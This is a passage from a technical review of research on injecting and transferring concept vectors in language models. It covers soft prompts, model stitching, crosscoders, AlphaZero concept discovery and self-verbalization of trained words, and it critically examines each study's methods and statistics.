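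The same approach can carry specific facts when the second network receives them in an organized form. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Albert Einstein, facial hair, walrus moustache). *ConceptFormer* (Barmettler, Bernstein and Rossetto, 2025) trains a network to turn a person, place or other entity in Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, into one or more input vectors. For each entity, the network receives up to 100 neighbouring entities and their relations. The vectors are inserted after the entity's name in a prompt, and a frozen GPT-2 with about 0.1 billion parameters continues the text.

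The test sentences stop just before a fact, and Hit@10 measures how often the right continuation is among the model's ten most probable ones. The added vectors raised Hit@10 by up to 272 percent on Wikipedia sentences and up to 348 percent on synthetic ones. A single vector raised it by up to 213 percent on the Wikipedia sentences. That was significantly better than writing the triples out in the prompt, which took 130 times as many input tokens.

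These gains are relative, so they may look larger than they are. An increase of 272 percent could be from 10 to 37.2 percent or from 2 to 7.4 percent. Appearing among the top ten is also a much easier standard than the one for the Austral Tower questions, which required the right answer. Still, each subject entity appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so the network could not have memorized a vector for each test subject. It must have learned something general about expressing facts in a form GPT-2 can use.

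The Austral Tower vector came from gradient descent on one long article, and the training did not specifically reward preserving any particular fact. ConceptFormer learned from millions of sentences in which the missing word was always a fact about the entity. This difference may explain why ConceptFormer's vectors carried facts better, and it suggests that one vector can convey more than the tower vector did.

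The facts may not have been new to GPT-2. Barmettler and colleagues say their synthetic sentences don't overlap with the training data because another language model wrote them. The wording is new, but the facts about Einstein appear all over the web. Some of the gain could therefore come from strengthening facts that a small model had learned poorly. Using invented entities with invented triples would remove this doubt, and they would be easy to produce. Even then, the experiment would test new combinations of familiar concepts, since a vector can add the fact that Einstein had a moustache only if GPT-2 has already learned what a moustache is.

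### A model with a direction for every concept

All these methods have to find a vector that a finished model will respond to. Steerling-8B has a vector for each concept built in. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe this model from Guide Labs, which fills in masked words in blocks instead of strictly predicting the next one. They compiled a list of over 33,000 concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. Between the model's last layer and its final matrix, they inserted a module that rewrites the activation as

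h = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + (concepts without labels) + (remainder).

Each K is a trained vector for one labelled concept, and each k is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how strongly that concept applies.

Injecting a concept should be easy in such a model because the concept's direction and meaning are already known. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 random concepts near the end of pretraining, before any training for steering. They added each concept's vector to the activations from a chosen layer onward, and an LLM judge scored the resulting text from 0 to 2.

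| Condition | Concept present | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Injection | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Injection brought out the concept slightly more strongly than a description did, but produced much worse writing. Roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never became active at any injection strength (k stayed near zero), even though the injected vector was the one the module uses for the concept.

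Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the model having had no injections during pretraining, and so no mechanism for responding to them. This can only be part of the explanation, because the model was never trained with injections of frequent concepts either, yet it evidently responded to those more reliably. The amount of training on a concept must therefore matter too.

Their attempt to fix the problem supports the same conclusion. They trained the model's weights further while injecting concept vectors, and rewarded the model for activating the right k concepts and for producing words typical of the injected concept. They then compared two runs of 10 billion tokens that differed only in whether they included this steering practice. The concept score rose from 1.072 to 1.208 without the practice and to 1.244 with it, so on average most of the improvement in expressing concepts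 came from ordinary training. The practice made a bigger difference to quality, which was 0.989 without it and 1.139 with it. These averages don't show what happened to the rare concepts that had failed. The reward for typical words also makes the concept score harder to interpret, because a model can learn to produce a subject's vocabulary without using the concept correctly.

Every Steerling concept had labelled examples in the training data, so none was absent. If injection often fails for concepts that are merely rare, it probably won't work well for concepts missing from the training data. However, Steerling's architecture is unusual, and the experimenters used its built-in vectors instead of searching for better ones by gradient descent.

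### Dimensions reserved for chosen concepts

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) trained Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to use injected concepts. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions in its residual stream for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. They first trained the model with the correct values written into those dimensions at every layer, so that it could learn to use them. They then stopped supplying the values and added a loss that trained the model to produce them itself.

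Overwriting the 16 dimensions afterwards changed what the model wrote. With "animals" forced on and "dogs" forced off, it responded to a request for a funny story by writing about an owl and a squirrel. With "programming", "animals" and "dogs" all forced on, it wrote about a dog learning to code. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method works, but combining the concepts in one story requires more than inserting a few related words.

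The model also came to rely on the reserved dimensions. Ye and Cui fitted linear classifiers to detect each concept from the model's activations before and after this training, excluding the reserved dimensions the second time. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 71.9 percent, while accuracy on finance, which had no reserved dimensions, fell by only 1.6 points. They think the model lost part of its old representation because a second copy wasted space.

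The experiment supports the idea that a model responds better to an injected signal when it has been trained to use that signal, but it doesn't show that the signal can add a concept. Phi-3-Mini already had a concept of dogs, and Ye and Cui moved part of it into dimensions they chose. They also trained all 3.8 billion parameters on about 100 million tokens of text about these concepts. If they had chosen an unknown concept, the model could have learned it from the text through ordinary training, and the reserved dimensions would only have given experimenters a convenient way to turn it on and off.

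### Two models that differ in one concept

The decisive experiment would train two models from the same random weights and on the same texts in the same order, except that only the informed model would be trained on texts about the concept. The naive model would get neutral texts of the same length in their place. The experimenter would then freeze the naive model, add a vector for the concept and check whether it now behaves like the informed model.

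This design provides what the tower study lacks, a model that really has the concept and can serve as the target. The gap closed becomes

(naive model with vector − naive model) / (informed model − naive model),

where each term is a score on questions that require using the concept. Suppose the informed model answers 80 percent correctly and the naive model 30 percent. If the vector raises the naive model's score to 55 percent, it closes half the gap. If the full definition in the prompt raises it to 70 percent, it closes 80 percent of the gap, so the frozen weights can do much more with the concept than this vector lets them. If the definition also stops at 55 percent, the weights are more likely to be the obstacle.

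Two models can get the same total score with different answers, so the experimenter should also compare individual answers and, where possible, internal activations. Even models that learned the concept from the same text will disagree somewhat if they started from different random weights. Training a third model with the concept from another random start would show how much disagreement to expect. Testing a random vector of the same length and a vector for a similar concept would show whether the improvement depends on this particular vector.

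The hardest part of testing with a real concept is keeping it out of the naive model's training data. Deleting every text that contains the word "recasting" would still leave thousands of conversations in which a teacher recasts a pupil's sentence. Training two large models also takes a lot of compute. Pretraining Steerling-8B alone took about 161,000 GPU-hours.

An invented concept avoids most of this. The experimenter could train two copies of an existing model a little further on ordinary text, adding articles about the Austral Tower to only one copy's data. The naive copy would then receive the vector. This would take much less compute than pretraining two models, and the invented details would certainly be absent from the model beforehand. The informed copy might learn the tower less thoroughly than a model learns a real landmark from thousands of different sources, so the comparison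 would be meaningful only if the informed copy scored high.

Towers are also an easy case, because the model already has all the parts. A harder case would be an operation or rule that can't easily be built from familiar concepts, like the counting task that trained prefixes failed at in the toy experiments by Petrov and colleagues. But those experiments didn't include a twin trained on counting from the start, so they don't show what the prefix should have produced.

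None of the studies of towers, wugs, hidden words, knowledge graphs or built-in concepts trained a pair of models that differed in this way. Madsen and colleagues used the most similar design, but their two training runs differed in whether the model practiced with injection, not in whether it learned a concept. With a matched pair, an experimenter could also extract the vector from the informed model and inject it into the naive one, instead of training it on definitions, if a direction in the activations means the same thing in both models.

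## Carrying a concept from one model to another

A model that has a concept can supply both a direction to inject and a standard for judging a model that lacks the concept. But two models don't share coordinates. The 500th number in one model's residual stream doesn't correspond to the 500th number in another's, and the two streams often have different numbers of dimensions. Experimenters therefore have to translate the direction, and they can mistake a bad translation for a missing concept.

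### Stitching two models together

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, translated activations using a matrix and an offset, which together they call a stitch. They paired a smaller and a larger model from the same family (GPT-2, Pythia or Gemma-2). If a is the smaller model's activation at some token and b is the larger model's activation at the same token, the two stitches are

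up(a) = P↑a + c↑ and down(b) = P↓b + c↓.

They trained both together on ordinary web text by minimizing the average of

|up(a) − b|² + |down(b) − a|² + |down(up(a)) − a|² + |up(down(b)) − b|².

The first two terms measure each stitch's error in reconstructing the other model's activations. The last two measure how much activations change when mapped to the other model and back, so they train the stitches to undo each other. The researchers picked a layer in the smaller model and matched it with the layer in the larger model whose activations correlated best with its own.

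Chen and colleagues tested each stitch by running text through the early layers of one model, translating the activations, and having the later layers of the other model predict the next token. Going from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B raised the loss from the 9B model's normal 2.36 to 3.28 (39 percent). Going from 9B to 2B raised it from the 2B model's normal 2.52 to 2.73 (8.3 percent). They describe their results as close to normal performance, which is generous for the 2B-to-9B stitch. Its loss is 0.92 higher than normal, so the probability it gives the correct token is about 2.5 times lower on (geometric) average, and it predicts text worse than the 2B model does alone. The GPT-2 stitches did better than this one, with increases of 11 and 9.1 percent.

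Translating a steering vector requires only the matrix. If we add αv to the activation before translating it, then

up(a + αv) = up(a) + αP↑v,

so the offset has no effect on the added part. Temperatures work the same way. To convert 20 °C to Fahrenheit, one multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, but a *rise* of 20 °C is a rise of 36 °F, without the 32. Chen and colleagues then rescale P↑v to length 1.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses a different rule for a probe, which reads a concept from an activation instead of adding it. The probe's direction must be multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. This is the same as translating the second model's activation back into the first model's space and applying the original probe there. The paper also notes that researchers fit these maps without any texts about the concept. A translated direction can therefore work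 only to the extent that both models encode the concept along directions that the map happens to match.

### Steering with a translated vector

Chen and colleagues tested translated vectors for 20 European languages. They took the difference of means between each language and English, using 100 paired examples from the European Parliament's proceedings. They then steered the Gemma models on 163 prompts that didn't specify a language, and counted replies in the target language. Without steering, there were almost none. The table shows the percentages for some of the languages.

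| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

German transferred almost perfectly, but Czech hardly transferred at all. Greek is the most informative case because both models have a direction that reliably makes them answer in Greek, yet the 2B model's direction worked only 4 percent of the time after translation to the 9B model. The 9B model wasn't missing Greek, so the translation between the models must have failed.

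French is odd for a different reason, since the translated vector worked much better than the 9B model's own. The 9B model's own vectors succeeded at most 9 percent of the time for nine languages. Those nine are consecutive when sorted by two-letter code, from French (fr) to Romanian (ro), so the cause may be a fault in that part of the experiment rather than the languages themselves. These low success rates also distort the summary measure, which divides the translated vector's success rate by that of the model's own vector and caps the result at 1. French gets a 1 because the model's own vector did so badly. Latvian in the 9B model gets a 0, even though there was no successful vector to compare with. Chen and colleagues find that the ratios cluster around 0 and 1, but some of that pattern comes from cases like these.

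Languages that are more common in web text transferred better. The stitches were trained on the same collection of mostly English text, so they had little chance to learn how the two models' Greek activations correspond. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than those for language. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is because these vectors came from chat prompts, which contain special formatting tokens that were absent from the stitches' training text.

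The choice of layers can strongly affect whether a transfer works. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), one transfer between the same two Llama models succeeded about 2 percent of the time with one way of matching layers and about 89 percent with another.

With a suitable map, a steering direction can work in models much larger than the one it came from. *VERS* (2026) took a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and translated it for larger Qwen3 models, up to one with 235 billion. The translated direction shortened the output and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt at every size tested. However, its strength needed separate tuning for each model, and all the models came from one family.

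A translated vector might also have an effect simply because injecting any large vector changes the text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a map on some concepts that two models share and tests it on others. As controls, it compares the translated vector with a random direction, the second model's own vector, and a vector translated by a map fitted on deliberately mismatched concepts. If the mismatched map worked equally well, the effect would not depend on matching the concepts correctly.

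### When the second model lacks the concept

All these tests used concepts that both models already had. There are two reasons to expect transfer to be harder when the second model lacks the concept.

One is the rank limit. P↑ has only as many columns as the smaller model has dimensions, and every vector it produces is a combination of those columns. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so translated directions can span at most 64 percent of the larger model's dimensions. In the other direction, P↓ must send a space of at least 1,280 dimensions to zero. Chen and colleagues say the rank limit partly explains why whole SAEs transferred poorly. When they moved one from 2B to 9B without retraining it, the share of variation it failed to explain rose from 21 to 42 percent.

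The missing dimensions don't seem to matter much for ordinary text. Translating the 9B model's activations into the 2B model's space and back raised the 9B model's loss by only 13 percent. But losing one rare concept would barely change the average loss on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues examined individual features in GPT-2 and found that those related to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those related to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, which are probably the concepts one would want to transfer.

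The other problem would remain even if both models had the same number of dimensions. Suppose the informed model has coordinates for towers, Montevideo and the fictional Austral Tower, while the naive model has only the first two. The map that best predicts the naive model's activations copies the first two coordinates and ignores the third, because the third adds no information about them. A steering vector of (2, 1, 2) then becomes (2, 1), losing the part specific to the Austral Tower. Rescaling the result to length 1 gives (0.89, 0.45), which hides the loss. The vector now means "tower in Montevideo", about as much as Sastre and Rosá's trained vector conveyed.

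Real models are less tidy than this, and an imperfect map would send the third coordinate somewhere. But researchers fit the map to the naive model's activations, which contain no information about where a concept that model doesn't represent should go. Twin models might avoid this problem because they are copies of one model and start with the same coordinates, so an experimenter might not need a map.

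### Finding features that only one model has

Before transferring a missing concept, experimenters have to find one. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. It describes both models' activations on the same text using one list of feature strengths f, but with separate directions for each model:

h_A ≈ f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + … and h_B ≈ f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …

A feature with a long direction in model A and a very short one in model B presumably belongs to A. The usual measure is |dᴬ| / (|dᴬ| + |dᴮ|), where dᴬ and dᴮ are the feature's directions in the two models. It is 0.5 for an evenly shared feature and 1 for one found only in A. Lengths of 9 in A and 1 in B give 0.9.

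Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used this method to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which have different architectures. Standard crosscoders tend to learn shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the loss more. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama averaged only 0.89. The researchers therefore reserved 5 percent of the features for each model and forced their directions in the other model to be exactly zero. On artificial data with known answers, this version found more of the features that belonged to only one model, but usually with more false positives. The researchers chose the 5 percent themselves, so it doesn't measure how many concepts either model lacks.

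There is no known list of which features are exclusive to one real model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They steer model A with a feature's direction, use a stitch to translate that direction for model B, and steer model B with the translation. Claude Opus 4.1 then rates the similarity of the resulting behaviour from 1 to 5. The score is 6 minus that rating, so a feature whose effect doesn't transfer at all gets 5.

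Qwen's feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and Llama's feature for American exceptionalism both scored 5. Steering with each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. These are selected cases, and most features in the reserved sets did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

The score treats failure to transfer as evidence that a feature is exclusive, which is risky. Gemma-2-2B's Greek vector would probably get a high exclusivity score, even though the 9B model has an effective Greek vector of its own. Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that a feature found only in Qwen doesn't mean that Llama lacks the concept, only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart of Qwen's direction. A useful check would be to extract a direction for the same concept from the second model's own activations. If that direction steers the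 second model, the failure is in the map. If it doesn't, the concept may be missing, or the extraction may have failed, as it apparently did for French.

The opposite mistake, treating a feature as shared when it isn't, also happens. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small models from scratch, a standard transformer and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared although their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that standard crosscoders overestimate shared structure when two models' activations differ substantially.

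The conclusion is plausible, but cosine similarity is weak evidence for it here. The two models don't share coordinates, so even a perfectly shared feature could have unrelated directions in them. Some supposedly shared features had exactly opposite directions, which is too unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a side effect of how the crosscoder was trained. Jiralerspong and Bricken's tests on artificial data are better evidence of the bias, because the crosscoders consistently learned the exclusive features later than the shared ones.

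Overestimating how much structure two models share hides concepts that one of them lacks, and a poor map between the models makes some concepts look missing when they are not. Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred whole steering vectors from Llama to Qwen with a method that has a related limitation. They rebuilt Llama's vectors for flattery, evil and hallucination from the Qwen directions of similar shared features. The rebuilt flattery vector produced very similar behaviour in Qwen, but the method cannot transfer a feature that only Llama has, because it uses only shared features.

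Establishing that a concept is absent is easier when both models are stages of the same training run. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) trained crosscoders on successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, Pythia-1B's accuracy at choosing the right verb form for a subject rose from near chance to over 90 percent. The researchers estimated how much removing each feature would hurt this choice at each checkpoint, then compared the sizes of the effects. For one feature that detects prepositions, the final checkpoint accounted for 99 percent of the total effect across the three checkpoints compared. This comparison measures whether the model uses a feature, which the length of a direction does not. An early checkpoint would also be a good recipient for a later checkpoint's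 direction, since both share the same training texts and starting weights.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts

Chess researchers have used an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero as a learner, training its weights instead of injecting a vector. AlphaZero was trained without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have.

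Before moving, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of the game. Let z⁺_t be its activation after t moves of the continuation it prefers, and z⁻_t its activation at the same depth in a worse one. The researchers looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values for which

v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t for every t.

Minimizing that sum makes most of the numbers in v zero. An all-zero vector also meets these conditions, so the computation must require some margin too. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Because the conditions cover whole sequences of moves, v should represent a reason for the plan, not a feature of a single position. The researchers concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move.

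Many such vectors represent familiar ideas or fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn from them. For each vector, they collected positions in which it satisfied the conditions. The student was the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 percent of those positions. This requirement eliminated 97.6 percent of the vectors. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

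Student models trained on a concept's positions improved more on unseen positions of the same kind than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the concept-trained students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. A final filter kept only vectors that were easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. It removed 27.1 percent of the remaining vectors, and about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

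Language-model studies rarely have a test this complete. The student demonstrably played differently before training, the test positions were new to it, and the comparison with random positions controlled for the general benefit of learning from a stronger player. Success meant matching the moves of a model that had the concept, so the researchers didn't need an LLM judge. They also discarded concepts that failed, whereas a language-model study usually reports an average over a list of concepts chosen in advance.

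The vector only selected the examples, and the student learned from them by changing its weights, so the test doesn't show that a frozen model can acquire a concept from a vector. Low agreement with the final version may also mean that the student was weaker in those positions for other reasons. Students trained on a concept's positions also improved more on random positions than students trained on random ones did, so some of the benefit may have come from unusually instructive positions rather than one specific concept. Training a single vector instead of the student's weights would directly test whether a frozen model can acquire the concept.

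Schut and colleagues next tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
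| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 percent correct. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small if it describes the variation between concepts, because these counts imply at least 0.3. With an error of 0.3, the gain would still be between two and three standard errors above zero.

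The comments suggest that the grandmasters found something unfamiliar. In one puzzle, AlphaZero first moves its bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king. This makes it worthwhile to give up its queen several moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a natural developing move instead, and found another plan for the same concept useful but "not natural". But Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. A grandmaster could learn to play more like AlphaZero in such positions without learning the idea that v represents.

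The sample is also too small to show which concepts people can learn. Each grandmaster received different concepts, so a difference in scores between two concepts could equally come from a difference between the players. Each score is based on only about four puzzles per concept before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and four after, so solving one more puzzle changes it by about 25 percentage points, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Seeing the solutions may also have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues consider this less likely for players who routinely look for such moves, but they can't rule it out. The grandmasters had no comparison group like the one for the student networks, which trained on random positions.

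## Checking what the added vector means

The grandmasters could comment on what they had learned. Researchers can similarly ask a language model about a new word by putting the word in an ordinary English question. The answer may be invented, so they need a way to test it, as well as checks that don't depend on the model's own account.

### Asking the model about a new word

Hewitt and colleagues call the model's own description of a new word self-verbalization. It is surprising that this works at all, since Gemma's training examples only showed how to respond to a request for a ~c answer and never described the concept. The simplest version asks for synonyms:

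1. Ask Gemma to list five synonyms for ~c before it answers, and end the prompt with the sentence from training, "Give me a ~c answer."
2. Write the first words of Gemma's reply for it ("Ok, here's a list of 5 synonyms"), so that it continues with a list.
3. Put one of the listed words in place of ~c in the training sentence, as in "Give me a tiny answer", and ask the test questions.
4. Compute the gap closed, as for the new word itself.

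Steps 3 and 4 are the plug-in evaluation, which tests whether a description has the same effect as the word. This is easier to measure than whether the description is true.

For longer descriptions, the researchers gave Gemma a 12-item questionnaire asking for synonyms, a description of ~c responses, the tone Gemma will use, and an instruction that would cause the behaviour, each in three wordings. Gemma also answered nearly the same questions without the new word. Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed both sets of answers into one instruction for the plug-in evaluation. The table shows the percentage of the gap closed.

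| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36 | 39 | 24 (voluminous) |
| Short text | 105 | 110 | 58 (identical) |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 (statement) |
| Frequent "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 (single) |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 (unparalleled) |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 (nonfunctional) |
| Wrong answer | 103 | 127 | 24 (tiny) |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

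The average of 83 percent for long descriptions includes two overshoots. Counting those as 100 percent would lower it to 78.

It is also unclear how much of the 83 percent comes from Gemma's descriptions of its own behavior. Gemma writes its questionnaire answers with the new word in the prompt, so the word also affects their style. If the word makes Gemma terse, Gemini can detect the terseness without any description of it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", where Gemini may have detected how often Gemma used "like". A simple control would be to give Gemini a few ordinary answers that Gemma wrote with the new word in the prompt, and ask Gemini for an instruction. If that instruction worked equally well, Gemma's descriptions would have added nothing.

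Another problem is that a description can score highly without matching what the training responses were meant to illustrate. The training responses for "wrong answer" came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. Gemini's instruction, which scored highest, was to give replies that are often one random word or a random string of characters. Gibberish isn't a correct answer, so it still rates as wrong. The instruction closed 127 percent of the gap, which corresponds to a wrongness rating of about 9.3 out of 10, compared with 7.6 for the training responses. Plug-in evaluation scored this description above the trained word because it used the same judge and the same one-dimensional scale.

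The synonyms probably reflect where training began more than what the vector learned, because they look like synonyms of the starting words. Training for "like" started from the vector of the word "single", and Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". Training for short text started from "accurate" and produced "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". "Accurate" also closes 27 percent of the gap for short text without any training, so the 58 percent for "identical" is less impressive than it looks. Plug-in scores would be easier to interpret beside the score of an arbitrary adjective.

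### The word "lack"

The idea for plug-in evaluation came from an informal experiment. Hewitt and colleagues had trained a word to stand for single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma made up an Ancient Greek origin for the word, said it meant "not" or "without", and listed synonyms including "no", "lack", "absence" and "void". Hewitt recalls that they first considered "lack" a negative result because they had hoped for something like "short" or "concise". They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer".

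The average answer dropped from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training responses averaged 1.2 sentences, so

gap closed = (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 27.1 / 41.7 ≈ 65%.

When asked for a tiramisu recipe and a "lack" answer, Gemma replied mostly with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word "lack" also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They seem odd or unrelated to people but reliably cause the same behaviour in the model. "Unrivaled" is another example, since asking for an unrivaled answer closes 25 percent of the gap for flattery. Conversely, a word that makes sense to people can fail to cause the behaviour. Asking Gemma for a detailed answer made its answers slightly shorter than usual (733 words instead of 778), although people would accept "detailed" as a description of long answers.

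Plug-in evaluation only tests a description's effect on a model, so a description can work without making sense to a person. A word influences the output through everything the model associates with it, and "lack" may bring in bareness and missing content as well as its dictionary meaning. "A lack answer" is also not normal English, so the model has to infer what the user wants. Hewitt thinks "lack" describes the trained word better than "single-sentence" because it reproduces the terse tone of the training responses. The more ordinary "statement" did better on sentence count alone, averaging 7.0 sentences.

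The effect of "lack" probably doesn't come from putting just any strange noun in the sentence, because "record", another of Gemma's synonyms, closed none of the gap. "Lack" also affected Gemini, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to Gemma's weights, although Google made both models and they may have learned similar associations from similar data. But a person who read that the new word means "lack" would not predict one-sentence answers, so the synonym is much more useful for controlling the model than for understanding it.

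### Training a model to read vectors

A model can also learn to describe vectors. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) injected the directions of SAE features into Gemma 3 models and trained the later layers to write each feature's explanation from Neuronpedia, the website of automatically labelled features that AxBench used. They tested the models on features that were not in the training data. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the new explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52 to 56 percent of features sampled from the whole SAE at layer 16, and for about a quarter at layer 53. The one-billion-parameter model never got above 20 percent, except on a set of features from the start of the SAE's list, which were generally easier.

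An LLM judge decided whether two explanations agreed, and Neuronpedia's explanations can be wrong, so Meng and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't establish correctness. Their approach also changes the weights, so a correct explanation shows that the trained model can recover the meaning from the vector, but the frozen model may not be able to use it.

### Soft prompts inside a sentence

A soft prompt has no name that a user could ask about. People usually try to interpret one by finding the real words with the most similar input vectors, but this fails. For a soft prompt trained to make answers concise, the closest words include "London" and a Bengali word for "of individuals", all with cosine similarities of about 0.09.

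*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a post on a researcher's own website, tests whether it helps to train the soft prompt inside a sentence. The experiments used Gemma-3-4B-IT and soft prompts of four vectors. Instead of example answers, the target was the same model's behaviour with a known instruction, such as "Be concise." This gives each soft prompt a correct description to compare with. Training minimized the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another:

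D = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t)),

where p(t) is the probability of token t with the instruction and q(t) its probability with the soft prompt. Suppose the instruction gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the unprompted model gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.19. If the soft prompt changes the probabilities to 0.77 and 0.23, the divergence falls to 0.003, so the soft prompt has closed almost 99 percent of it.

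One soft prompt came before the user's message, as usual. The other filled the blank in short commands such as "Be ___.", "Act ___." and "You should ___.", which varied during training so that the vectors would work in more than one command. On the instruction "be concise", the first reduced the divergence by 97 percent and the second by 99 percent.

The model described the two soft prompts very differently. When the researcher asked about the one in front of the message, one reply mentioned being concise, but another was "Rewrite." and another said the instruction meant to continue the text. For the one trained inside a command, the replies included the exact instruction, "Be concise." When the soft prompts were trained to make the model answer in Spanish, it described the first kind only *in* Spanish, but for the second it wrote "Please respond in Spanish."

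As the Spanish replies show, a soft prompt that changes every answer also changes the answer when the model is asked to describe it. In a command, the vectors take the position of an adjective or a phrase, which the model can apparently refer to without acting on it. The post suggests that neologisms can be described for the same reason, since they are also trained inside a sentence. This is plausible, but Hewitt and colleagues didn't compare training with and without a sentence.

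### Counting shared SAE features

The fourth check listed at the start of the report is whether an added vector activates the same internal features as the original concept. In an SAE at layer 17, the instruction "Be concise." activated 532 features. The soft prompt in front of the message activated five of them, and the one trained inside commands activated 36. The instruction for Spanish activated 210 features, of which the corresponding soft prompts activated 10 and 27.

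Jaccard overlap is a common way to express such counts. It divides the number of features active in both cases by the number active in at least one:

J = shared / (active for A + active for B − shared).

The Jaccard index J runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. The counts for the two instructions give only upper limits on J, because they omit features that the soft prompt activates but the instruction doesn't. For the conciseness instruction, J is at most 5/532 = 0.009 with the soft prompt in front of the message and 36/532 = 0.068 with it inside a command. For the Spanish instruction, the limits are 10/210 = 0.048 and 27/210 = 0.129.

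For conciseness, the soft prompt trained inside commands lacks at least 93 percent of the instruction's internal features, so the post's conclusion that it recovers those features is too strong. However, the 36 shared features include the ones that look most relevant, with labels such as "conciseness / summary" and "length / brevity". The other features may respond to the instruction's particular words or their position, and a soft prompt could carry the concept without them. To find out which features matter, the researcher could turn them off one at a time and see whether the answers got longer.

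The low count for the other soft prompt is even harder to interpret, because the SAE's reconstruction error on that prompt at layer 17 was about 50 times its error on random tokens. When an SAE reconstructs an activation this badly, its features leave out most of what the activation contains. The five shared features, mostly detectors for anomalies and noise, may therefore reflect the SAE's limitations more than the soft prompt's content. Still, the two soft prompts produced almost the same next-token probabilities from very different activations, so behaviour alone couldn't have distinguished them.

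### A target without an instruction

The third target in the same post was a steering vector along what earlier work called the assistant axis, a direction that runs from the usual helpful assistant to intense role-play. With the vector injected, the model responded to a request to describe a perfect morning with brooding literary prose about damp clinging to the window. There was no instruction to recover, so this is a better test of whether a description can tell us something new.

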